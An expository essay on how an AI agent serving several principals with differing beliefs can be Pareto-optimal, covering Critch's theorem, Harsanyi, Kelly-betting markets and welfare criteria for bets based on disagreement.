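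The starting weights never change. If the principals compare whole policies in advance, equal weights select the bet. Applying equal weights afresh after the reading is a mistake, because it ignores that Alice and Bob valued each outcome by how likely they thought it was.

After a red reading, Bob has lost the bet and would like to renegotiate, but Alice has no reason to let him. Critch and Russell think that contracts between people with different beliefs tend to contain hidden bets like this one. They also think that making the bets explicit might help the parties agree, provided they are still willing to honour the contract once they know who has won.

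### Harsanyi's theorem as a special case

Critch's result extends a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose that a society and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. *Measure of Morality* (2025) gives a formal statement. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights are the same in every state and for every policy. The theorem fails if people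 use their own subjective probabilities.

Critch's formula gives Harsanyi's fixed weights when the principals agree about the facts. All the principals then assign the same probability to any given reading, so each weight is multiplied by the same number, and rescaling returns it to its original value. If Alice and Bob were both 90 per cent sure of red, the bet would be worth 27 to her and 3 to him, and he would refuse it.

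In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, Critch said that shared belief is a key but usually unstated assumption of Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem is stated as if the probabilities were facts available to everyone.

### One prior over the facts, or over whole outlooks

If the principals share a utility function, as the sisters do, the weighted sum is the expectation of that function under the mixture prior, so the composite agent is an ordinary Bayesian from the start. No Pareto-optimal policy requires the farm's credence in a dry week to go below Ruth's 30 per cent or above Ana's 80. Both sisters objected to the almanac's 5 per cent because it lay outside that range. When the weights shift, the farm is only learning about the weather. The argument for one prior therefore succeeds easily in this case, though only in the sense that the farm acts on a mixture of the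 sisters' priors.

The starting weights, however, come from bargaining power, even though they take the place of a Bayesian's prior probabilities in the formula. If Ana owned most of the land and had insisted on 70 per cent of the influence, the farm's credence in a dry week would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under equal weights. The extra 10 points come from Ana's bargaining power, not from evidence about the weather. The theorem even allows one principal to have all the weight. The section on Nash bargaining discusses how the parts might settle on their weights.

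When the principals want different things, each weight applies to a principal's beliefs and goals together. A red reading increases the influence of Alice's forecasts and her goals by the same factor. Critch finds this a little counterintuitive, since the machine has to give more weight to the better predictor's goals as well as to her predictions.

If the robot averaged Alice and Bob's beliefs and utilities separately, with equal weights, and then maximised expected utility, it would always split the cake, although both of its owners would prefer the bet. Their average utility is 20 if they share the cake and 15 if either of them gets all of it. Their average credence in red is 50 per cent, but a different average would not change the robot's choice, because the average utility does not depend on the colour.

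Economists proved long before Critch that this problem is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values depend only on the members' values. They showed that if such a group respects unanimous beliefs and always makes Pareto-optimal decisions, it must take its beliefs from a single member.

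In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar conclusion for groups whose preferences satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, the usual foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities. Under weak versions of the Pareto principle, one member's preferences dictate the group's. Under a strong version, no rule works. He excludes cases in which some members' beliefs or utilities are combinations of the others', and compromise is possible in some of those cases, such as when sisters have different beliefs but the same utility function.

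Critch's robot avoids the impossibility because it does not pair one belief about the cake with one goal that combines its owners' goals. Someone could still describe it as a Bayesian that is 50 per cent confident of red, but its utility function would then have to give Alice's wishes nine times the weight of Bob's if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green, although neither owner cares about the colour. The 50 per cent is also arbitrary, because a credence of 80 per cent in red describes the same choices if one scales down the utilities that follow a red reading and scales up those that follow a green one. When the parts have different goals, then, the composite agent has one prior over whole outlooks, but its choices do not reveal any one prior about the world.

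### Weaker demands and newer extensions

A group can average its members' beliefs and utilities separately if it gives up part of the Pareto principle. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler required a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree about the relevant probabilities. The group's beliefs and its utilities must then each be a weighted average of the members'. Under this condition the group doesn't have to accept the cake bet, which both principals like only because they disagree about the sensor. Economists call some agreements of this kind spurious unanimity, and a later section discusses whether the gains from them are real.

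Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires a group to maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. Given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, he finds that the group must take an ordinary average of its members' utilities and combine their beliefs by geometric pooling. For Alice and Bob, geometric pooling with equal weights also gives red a probability of 50 per cent, so his group would split the cake. The group gets a single prior, separate from its goals, by turning down a bet that both members want.

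The difficulty remains when beliefs are imprecise. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who each hold a set of priors and prefer one option to another only if every prior in their set favours it. If no prior belongs to everyone's set, a planner who obeys the Pareto principle must give some people zero weight. The paper proves a similar impossibility for a wider class of preferences.

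*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) avoids this by applying its Pareto principle only to people with the same tastes. It also allows the group, like each person, to hold a set of priors. Whichever prior one picks from each person's set, the group's set must contain some average of those picked. As with the sisters, a shared goal makes it possible to pool beliefs, but here the result can be a set of priors instead of a single one.

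Weights can also change when everyone agrees on the facts. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI agent whose principals discount the future at different rates, and gives an algorithm for maximising the sum of their discounted payoffs. Suppose Alice multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.9 for each step of delay and Bob by 0.5. After ten steps, a payoff of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it goes to Alice and 0.001 if it goes to Bob. The more patient principal therefore gains influence over time, regardless of how well she predicts.

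### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows Critch's formula. They adapted FrozenLake, a simple test program in which an agent moves around a grid and earns a reward for reaching a goal square, to include two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach a goal labelled 1 and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach a goal labelled 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20 per cent chance of carrying the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers calculated the policy with a planning method that finds good actions for a sample of 331 possible weights.

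The researchers first ran the agent in a world without slips. It set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of Principal 1's outlook by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight in a row multiplied them by almost six. In the ninth frame the agent headed for goal 1 instead. When they ran the same policy in the slippery world, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero at once and the agent headed for goal 2.

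To find out when the losing principal might be tempted to withdraw, the researchers ran 100 simulations from each point along the two routes, using the world that the loser believed in, and averaged the loser's future reward. In the world without slips, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Its high expectation was reasonable, because it believed that one move in five would slip, and a single slip would have given it all the weight. In the slippery world, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed with the first move.

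These runs illustrate the theorem but do not test it, since an agent that maximises the weighted sum is bound to behave this way. They also don't show whether real principals would accept such an agent. Reviewers for NIPS, the conference that published the work, noted that the grid had very few squares and that the agent always knew its position, although the theory was designed for agents with imperfect information. One argued that the work was planning rather than reinforcement learning, because the agent had both principals' models from the start. Another doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often choose a fairer outcome over one that favours the other side.

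### What the principals have to know and reveal

The theorem assumes that the principals have no private information left to share. If Bob had some, Alice might offer him part of her weight in return for it, and Critch lists finding a procedure for such trades as an open problem. He also doubts that common knowledge of a disagreement is realistic. He told Filan that, in his experience, people who keep talking about a persistent disagreement can always uncover a confusion, a miscommunication or a difference in information that neither side had noticed.

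Another problem is that a principal can sometimes gain by giving the agent an inaccurate model, although one of the NIPS reviewers suggested that principals have an interest in accuracy because accurate models gain weight. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is 90 per cent sure of red, reports 50 per cent. After a red reading her weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent, and she still gets the whole cake. After a green one it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36 per cent, which is just enough for the robot to split the cake. The lie raises Alice's expected utility from 27 to 29 and lowers Bob's from 27 to 18, each calculated from that person's real beliefs.

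*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) describes one line of research in which people misreport their opinions to bring the group's belief closer to their own. Alice instead hides her confidence in red to protect her weight, because a principal who seems less sure of winning loses less weight when she is wrong.

Critch's list of open problems also includes principals who could do better by walking away, principals who cannot state their priors and utilities precisely, and machines that other agents can copy or simulate. In the interview he added that people change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new, whereas his theorem treats them as ideal Bayesians.

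Critch does not recommend the formula as it stands. He studied Pareto-optimal policies because an unused improvement might be what a reluctant party needed in order to cooperate, and he hoped that nations might one day share control of a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. But a policy can also attract people because they are mistaken. Someone with inaccurate beliefs may gladly agree to it, lose a small bet at every step, and end up with almost no say in what the machine does. Critch told Filan that if his work ever did harm, it would most likely be because somebody simply ran the formula, and the people who had misjudged the future found out too late what they had agreed to.

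## Markets in which parts bet their influence, and why they act like Bayes' rule

Critch's robot changes its owners' weights because a designer wrote the changes into its policy. The parts of an agent can produce the same changes without a designer by betting against each other in an internal market, where they trade tickets that pay out according to what the agent later observes. Whether the market produces the same changes depends on how much each part stakes.

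### How much a Kelly bettor stakes

Suppose Ana has £100 and is 60 per cent sure that a coin will land heads. A ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 35p. She would maximise her expected wealth by spending everything on tickets, since each is worth 60p to her. She would then have a 40 per cent chance of losing it all, and if she bet this way on every toss, she would almost certainly end up with nothing.

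A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. (John Kelly published the method in 1956.) The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on an outcome she is unsure of. Suppose her credence in heads is p, a ticket costs m, and she spends a fraction f of her wealth. A head multiplies her wealth by 1 + f(1 − m)/m, and a tail multiplies it by 1 − f. Her expected logarithm is highest when

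f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

If p is below m, she bets on tails and stakes (m − p) / m. At 35p, Ana stakes 0.25 / 0.65 of her money, or £38.46.

With this stake, a head multiplies Ana's wealth by p/m and a tail multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). Abram Demski, who writes about the theory of rational agents, points out in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021) that she could get the same results by spending a fraction p of her money on heads tickets and the rest on tails tickets. Ana would spend £60 on heads at 35p and £40 on tails at 65p, and have £171.43 after a head or £61.54 after a tail. She has no reason to buy both kinds of ticket, but assuming she does makes the market easier to analyse. Kelly's original set-up, as *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes it, is similar. A gambler spreads all her money over the runners in a horse race, and it grows fastest if the fractions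 match the horses' true chances of winning.

### The market price and the payouts

Ruth also has £100, but she is only 10 per cent sure of heads. If both sisters split their money as above, Ana puts £60 on heads and Ruth puts £10. The tickets they buy with this £70 must pay out the whole £200 if the coin lands heads, so a ticket that pays £1 must cost 35p, which is the average of the sisters' credences.

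Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove the general result. If bettor i has a share w_i of the total wealth and a credence p_i in heads, the price at which buyers and sellers match is

m = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + … + w_np_n.

They describe their proof as a simpler derivation of a result by Mark Rubinstein. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates a lemma showing that the price is the plain average when everyone has the same wealth.

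After a head, bettor i's share of the wealth is w_i × p_i / m. Bayes' rule gives the same expression for the probability that bettor i has the right theory of the coin, if w_i was the probability before the toss. The same holds for tails.

| | Ana's wealth | Ruth's wealth | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | £100.00 | £100.00 | 50% |
| After a head | £171.43 | £28.57 | 86% |
| After a tail | £61.54 | £138.46 | 31% |

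After the coin lands heads, Ana has six times as much money as Ruth because she thought heads was six times as likely as Ruth did. The price of the next heads ticket rises from 35p to 53p, although neither sister has changed her mind about the coin.

### A pair of bettors and a single Bayesian

The sisters' aunt Meg has £200. She thinks either Ana or Ruth is right about the coin and gives each a probability of one half, so her credence in heads is 35 per cent. A stranger offers to take bets on either side at even odds. All three women are Kelly bettors, and the first toss lands heads.

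| | Bet on first toss | Wealth after a head | Bet on second toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £20 on heads | £120 | £24 on heads |
| Ruth | £80 on tails | £20 | £16 on tails |
| Ana and Ruth together | £60 on tails | £140 | £8 on heads |
| Meg | £60 on tails | £140 | £8 on heads |

Meg switches sides because the head makes her six times as confident in Ana's theory as in Ruth's, which raises her credence in another head to 53 per cent. The sisters' total bet switches because Ana now has six times as much money as Ruth. If the stranger sees only total stakes, he can't tell the sisters from Meg. The sisters therefore have one prior in the mixture sense from the first toss, even though they never agree.

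In each round, the sisters in effect make a joint bet with the stranger and a second bet with each other over how to divide whatever the pair ends up with. If the stranger charged a commission, they would do better to settle the second bet privately and bet only the difference with him. Otherwise they would pay commission on £100 of stakes in the first round, while Meg would pay it on £60.

Other ways of betting match Bayes' rule less closely. If each woman bet all her money on the outcome she thought more likely, Ana's £100 on heads would cancel Ruth's £100 on tails, while Meg would bet £200 on tails.

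### How far the market can fall behind its best member

Beygelzimer and colleagues use a standard argument from learning theory to show that the market does nearly as well as its best member, even if every member is wrong.

They measure accuracy by log loss. In each round, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened loses ln(1/q), which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 2.30 for 10 per cent. Let L be the market's total loss over all rounds, with its prices as forecasts, and let L_i be member i's total loss.

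1. Each round multiplies member i's share by her probability for what happened, divided by the market's probability for it.
2. Multiplying these ratios together over all the rounds gives e^(L − L_i), so a member who started with w_i ends with a share of w_i × e^(L − L_i).
3. No share can exceed 1, so w_i × e^(L − L_i) ≤ 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

The sisters each start with a share of one half, so the market's total loss can never exceed the better sister's by more than ln 2, or 0.69. After one head, the excess is 0.54. After ten heads in a row, it is almost 0.69, and further heads add practically nothing. With 100 members with equal starting shares, the limit is ln 100, or 4.6, however long the series runs, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

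The proof doesn't depend on how the outcomes arise, so it holds even if an opponent who knows all the forecasts chooses each outcome to make the market forecast badly. But it only compares the market with its members, so if Ana and Ruth both forecast badly, the market may too.

### One hundred bettors who never change their minds

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a larger market, in which 100 Kelly bettors started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each bettor had a fixed credence in the event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the market price stayed very close to the event's observed frequency so far. Because the credences were fixed, the price moved only through transfers of wealth.

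After 15 rounds, the event had occurred 10 times. Bettors with credences near two thirds had the most wealth, and the distribution of wealth across credences closely matched a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6. That Beta distribution describes the beliefs of a Bayesian who began by treating every frequency as equally likely and then saw 10 successes and 5 failures.

The match follows from the payout rule. Each success multiplies a bettor's wealth by p divided by the price, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − p) divided by the price of the opposite ticket. Everyone faces the same prices, so after 15 rounds wealth is proportional to p^10 × (1 − p)^5, the formula for the Beta curve, regardless of the order of the successes. The simulation illustrates the theorem rather than testing it, but the researchers also report that Kelly bettors still divided their wealth among themselves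 by Bayes' rule when the market included other kinds of bettors.

### Parts that partly defer to the market

Kelly stakes can be alarmingly large. At 35p, Ruth risks £71 of her £100 on a single toss. Many gamblers use fractional Kelly betting, staking a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the gambler Bill Benter did this to protect himself against errors in his estimates.

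Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a fractional Kelly bettor acts exactly like a full Kelly bettor with a credence of

λp + (1 − λ)m,

a compromise between her own credence and the market price. If both sisters use a fraction of 0.2, Ana bets as though she were 40 per cent sure of heads and Ruth as though she were 30 per cent sure. The price is still 35p, but after a head Ana has £114 and Ruth £86, a ratio of 4 to 3 instead of 6 to 1.

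When the fractions differ, the price is an average of the bettors' credences, weighted by each bettor's wealth times her fraction. If only Ana defers, the price falls from 35p to 18p, because Ruth now accounts for most of the betting. However much influence a part has, deferring to the whole reduces its effect on what the whole believes. If every part deferred completely, nobody would bet, so there would be no price to defer to.

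The researchers repeated their simulation with 100 bettors who all used a fraction of 0.2. The observed frequency settled towards 0.5, but the price kept swinging. The price behaved like a frequency that gives each past round 4 per cent less weight than the round after it, a figure the researchers tuned by hand. After 150 rounds and 69 successes, the distribution of wealth was still much flatter than the corresponding Beta curve. In a full Kelly market, most of the wealth would by then belong to bettors with similar credences, so another outcome would move little money and hardly change the price. Fractional betting leaves money with bettors who disagree, so each outcome keeps moving money between them and changing the price.

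Such a market does not follow Bayes' rule. Before any tosses, the average of the sisters' credences implies a 53 per cent chance of a second head if the first toss is a head. But after a head, a fraction of 0.2 brings the price only to 39p. If the farm traded tickets at both figures, an outsider could exploit the gap, just as he exploited the farm's fixed weights.

Deferring to the market can still be reasonable. If Ana's opinion rests on 5 tosses and she thinks the market's rests on 20, under a standard Bayesian model she should use a fraction of 5/25, or 0.2. But keeping the fraction fixed is a mistake. If she gives her own theory a probability of 20 per cent and the market's forecast 80 per cent, she should raise the 20 to 30 after the first head, because her theory predicted it better. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that bettors learn their fractions in much this way. A bettor who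 starts by trusting herself and the market equally can then lose at most half her wealth.

They also note that, in theory, a rational bettor among rational opponents should defer completely to the price, because it already contains at least as much information as she has. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants. The argument for deferring is weaker for Ana and Ruth, because their disagreement does not come from private information.

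### Assumptions about the bettors

The exact match with Bayes' rule requires logarithmic utility. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, studied a wider family of utility functions in which η measures the bettor's caution. Kelly betting is the case η = 1. More cautious bettors act as though their credences were closer to the market price. At η = 2, the sisters would trade at 32p, and after a head Ana would have about 2.4 times as much money as Ruth. Among bettors with identical exponential utility functions, wealth has no effect on the price, so a part could win every bet without gaining influence over the market's forecast.

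Storkey and colleagues used markets to combine machine-learning classifiers. Bettors with logarithmic utility, which makes the market act like Bayes' rule, generally produced worse forecasts than bettors with other utility functions in this family.

In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski reports that he expected to find an argument that repeated betting pushes every sensible bettor towards Kelly stakes, whatever her utility function, but could not. For example, someone who wants to maximise her expected money over a hundred independent bets should still stake everything each time the odds favour her. The economist Jan Mossin showed that certain other utility functions also let a bettor treat each bet as if it were her last. Demski does accept one argument for Kelly stakes that doesn't rely on logarithmic utility, which is that no rival strategy can finish ahead of them more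 than half the time. This might matter to parts that mainly want to outdo each other.

Kelly bettors in this model also ignore their own effect on the price. This is plausible in a market of thousands, but Ana makes up half of hers. If she knows how Ruth will respond to each price, her best plan is to buy about 73 tickets at 23p instead of 110 at 35p. After a head she would have £157 and Ruth £43, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Both sisters still want to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, but their wealth no longer follows Bayes' rule because Ana takes her effect on the price into account. Benter, too, limited his stakes partly because large bets moved the odds against him.

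Finally, the theorem assumes that every bet pays out before the next round. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) relaxes this assumption by valuing unfinished bets at the current market price. In its example, two forecasters with $50 each give the home team in a basketball game an 80 and a 50 per cent chance of winning, and they bet at a price of 65 per cent. After the first quarter, the more confident forecaster lowers his estimate to 50 per cent, and his holdings are now worth $45. He keeps lagging behind the other forecaster's changes of opinion and finishes $9.45 down. The two agree before the last quarter, so they close out their bets and the final score doesn't affect either of them.

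Beuoy treats each forecaster's money as a measure of credibility. In his simulations, these contests were generally better than the usual averages of forecasting error at telling a correct model from an incorrect one. But in the basketball example, one forecaster gained money because the other came to share its opinion, and it would have gained that money even if the opinion was wrong. A part can therefore gain influence by persuading the others before any observation has supported its opinion.

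### When the stake is influence

Ana can enjoy every extra pound, but an influence weight matters only through the decisions it changes. Demski became interested in this difference after Scott Garrabrant, another theorist, conjectured privately that a certain class of cooperative agents would bet their influence by Kelly's rule. Under Critch's theorem, the weights behind a Pareto-optimal policy must follow Bayes' rule, so they change as if the parts were making Kelly bets with them. Demski found this odd, because Kelly stakes make sense for someone whose utility is logarithmic in what she stakes, and few parts value influence that way. A small change in a part's weight often changes no decision, while a slightly larger one may change the agent's action. A selfish part should therefore ignore the small changes and plan its bets around the weights at which the agent's action would change.

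The robot and the cake show how much this can matter. Suppose Bob has 68 per cent of the influence and Alice has 32. If the weights stay fixed, giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.68 × 30 = 20.4, just above the 20 for splitting it, so he gets it all whatever its colour. If the two make a Kelly bet on the sensor instead, Bob's weight drops to 19 per cent after a red reading and rises to 95 per cent after a green one. He then gets the cake only if the reading is green. By his own beliefs, that prospect is worth 27, less than the certain 30 he would get with fixed weights.

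Demski concludes that parts who bet influence by Kelly's rule are acting for the good of the group, since the rule keeps their joint policy Pareto-optimal. Private gain explains more of their behavior than this suggests, and Demski later accepted that every part has a selfish reason to agree to a Pareto improvement. When Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the Bayesian weights select the bet in exactly the cases where both want it. Suppose half a cake were worth v instead of 20. Each expects 27 from the bet, so both would prefer it to sharing when v is below 27. After a red reading, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores v, so the robot also gives her the whole cake when v is below 27.

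Bob's refusal at 68 per cent is also consistent with Critch's theorem. A policy that always gives him the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, but the weighted sum selects it only if Alice's starting weight is below 1/19. If Bob can insist on that policy, his real share of the influence was above 94 per cent, whatever the robot's settings were. Demski compares weights to exchange rates, which set the terms of a trade but are not the goods traded. Bob and Alice can both have selfish reasons to agree on a whole policy, and its weights will then follow Bayes' rule. If they instead bet their influence one reading at a time, each for private gain, that influence is not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule.

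## Whether the gains from betting on a disagreement are real

Alice and Bob each start with half the influence over their robot, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different colour. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, a red reading takes Alice's weight to 0.9 and a green one takes it to 0.1. By her own credences, she expects it to end up, on average, at

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Bob also expects his own weight to average 0.82. The weights always sum to one, so the two expectations cannot both be accurate. Anyone with a single credence q in red expects Alice's weight to average 0.1 + 0.8q and Bob's to average 0.9 − 0.8q, which sum to one for any q. At q = 0.5, the average of their credences, neither weight rises or falls on average.

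The same thing happens with any weights and any disagreement. A part whose forecast differs from the mixture's always expects to gain weight, but under the mixture prior the expected change in each part's weight is zero. So an agent that takes every bet its parts want is acting on joint gains that aren't expected under any single set of beliefs.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want to end their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to do so. The rest want to keep their traditions and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone favours the bridge, but Mongin thinks an organisation that offered to pay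 for it should give this agreement no weight. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin argues that anyone who decides on behalf of a group needs reasons, and that a preference alone is not a reason. The reasons have to come from the members' beliefs and values. If these conflict, the decision-maker needs some way to choose between them, and the unanimous vote does not provide one. Mongin concludes only that the vote leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

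The bet on the cake has the same structure. Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, but Alice thinks red is likely and Bob thinks green is. Mongin shows that if two people satisfy Savage's axioms, have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they are spuriously unanimous on infinitely many choices.

Mongin also applies the argument to people who agree about all the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and help the poor. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both think the bridge is worth building overall. He considers this agreement spurious too. That seems to go too far, because it would discredit many ordinary compromises in which people want different things and nobody has made a mistake. His objection is stronger when people agree because they hold different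 beliefs, since at most one of two conflicting probabilities can be accurate.

### Trades that a single belief could support

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) object only to trades that depend on differing beliefs. They compare two mathematically identical trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the probability is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. Nobody has grounds to discourage the fruit swap, because tastes cannot be wrong. The bettors both expect to gain only because they disagree about a fact.

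Their no-betting criterion counts a change from arrangement g to arrangement f as an improvement if it meets two conditions:

- everyone whom the change affects prefers f by their own beliefs;
- there is some single probability distribution p₀ under which each of them would still prefer f.

Nobody has to hold the belief p₀. It only has to be possible for everyone to want the trade for compatible reasons.

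Suppose that without the bet, Alice and Bob would split the cake and get 20 each. If both had credence q in red, the bet would be worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. She would prefer it to splitting only if q were above 2/3, and he only if q were below 1/3. No value of q satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails.

The same is true of any pure bet over money between people who dislike risk or are indifferent to it, if their wealth was certain before the bet. Under a shared belief, each would want the bet only if it raised their expected wealth. It can't do that for all of them, because a bet only moves money between them and so leaves their total expected wealth unchanged.

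People who disagree can still have another reason to trade. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, who is 90 per cent sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk her own $1 million on it. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he will put up the money in return for half of the $10 million profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1, or $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would want it at any shared credence above 1/6, including either of their own.

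The criterion can be too lenient, because p₀ may give weight to possibilities that everyone has ruled out. Suppose two people each have a guaranteed payoff of 2 and consider a venture that pays them 3 and 0 in one case, 0 and 3 in another, and 4 each in a third. Each is certain of the case that pays them 3. The venture passes because a shared belief could favour the third case, which both consider impossible. Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that if one person must be wrong, both may be. But they admit that almost any trade could be approved by adding an imaginary case in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the criterion may also be too narrow for people who are not Bayesians.

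### Judging a trade by every belief in between

Failing the no-betting test does not make a bet worse than no bet. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to splitting the cake, so splitting the cake cannot rank above the bet under this test.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a criterion for judging whether such gains are real. They retell a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow contained natural down. Joe put the probability at 0.9 and Bob put it at 0.1. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35 (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100), but together they were sure to lose the $50 cost of the pillow.

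The belief-neutral criterion evaluates everyone's prospects by a single belief, and does this for every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. In one version, the evaluator adds up expected utilities using fixed weights, and one arrangement is inferior to another if its total is lower under all of these beliefs. The other version needs no fixed weights and counts an arrangement as inefficient if, under each belief, some alternative would help at least one person and hurt nobody. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next. By Joe's belief, for instance, both men would do better if Bob handed Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone.

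The cake bet fails both versions. With equal weights, the total is 30 whichever colour the sensor reports, while splitting the cake gives 40.

A trade between Ana and Ruth shows how the criteria apply to a mixture of insurance and betting. Suppose Ana's tea room earns £150 in a wet week and £50 in a dry one, while Ruth's ice-cream stall earns £50 in a wet week and £150 in a dry one. Both have logarithmic utility, so the sum of their utilities is the logarithm of the product of their incomes. As before, Ana puts the probability of a dry week at 80 per cent and Ruth puts it at 30 per cent.

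| | Ana, dry / wet | Ruth, dry / wet | Product in either week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | £50 / £150 | £150 / £50 | 7,500 |
| Full insurance | £100 / £100 | £100 / £100 | 10,000 |
| Insurance plus a bet | £130 / £70 | £70 / £130 | 9,100 |

Each sister, by her own credences, prefers full insurance to no trade, and insurance plus a bet to full insurance alone. The belief-neutral criterion with equal weights ranks full insurance first, insurance plus a bet second and no trade last. The no-betting criterion allows the move from no trade to full insurance, since a shared credence of 50 per cent would support it, and rejects the further move to insurance plus a bet. But it also allows moving directly from no trade to insurance plus a bet, because a shared credence of 50 per cent would support that too. The criterion can therefore reject a bet the sisters make separately but allow the same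 bet as part of an insurance deal.

The belief-neutral criterion is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose Bob had thought the pillow was poisonous, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow were worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open would then have made sense under Bob's belief but not under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend leaving people alone in such cases. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the same problem by studying how a planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are misspecified should choose which belief to use.

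Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion also assumes that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and it sets aside disagreements that come only from different priors. This assumption may not hold for the parts of an agent. Ana and Ruth have processed their evidence correctly, so the criterion from Gilboa and colleagues, which assumes no such error, applies more directly to them.

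### What an offer to bet reveals

Another person's opinion can be strong evidence. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Someone who has drawn white thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew black. If both report 10 per cent, a listener can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. The two people will infer this too once they hear each other's reports.

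An offer to bet can reveal the same kind of information. The no-trade theorem, which Brunnermeier and colleagues trace to Aumann, Milgrom and Stokey, and others, explains why private information alone does not lead rational people with a common prior to bet with each other. Suppose Ana and Ruth had the same prior, and consider all the circumstances in which both would agree to a particular bet. Ana's average winnings across those circumstances, weighted by the shared prior, equal Ruth's average losses, so they cannot both expect to gain. If it is common knowledge that both are willing to bet, at least one should reconsider.

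If Ana and Ruth have different priors, there is no shared average to take, so Ana can know exactly why Ruth wants to bet, learn nothing new from it and still expect to win.

The theorem does not establish whether someone in Ana's position ought to be so confident. Gilboa and colleagues concede that people who know their probabilities are unreliable might reasonably doubt that they should use them to maximise expected utility. A part that shared this doubt might stop betting, but only because it no longer relied on its prior alone.

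### Whether the whole has a standpoint of its own

Both criteria were designed for someone outside the group, such as a financial regulator, but a composite agent may have no outsider to consult. If it is nothing more than its parts, it has no beliefs of its own with which to overrule them. Alice and Bob have considered each other's views and still want the bet. Only someone whose credence in red is between 1/3 and 2/3 would think that splitting the cake is better for both of them than the bet. Neither Alice nor Bob has such a credence, so refusing the bet seems to impose an opinion that nobody in the group holds.

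A good reply to this uses a result from Gilboa and colleagues. They prove that no shared belief could support a trade exactly when the parties' utilities can be given fixed weights so that the weighted total does not rise in any possible outcome. For the cake bet, equal weights are enough, since the bet lowers the average utility whatever the colour. The robot can therefore refuse the bet without any opinion about the colour.

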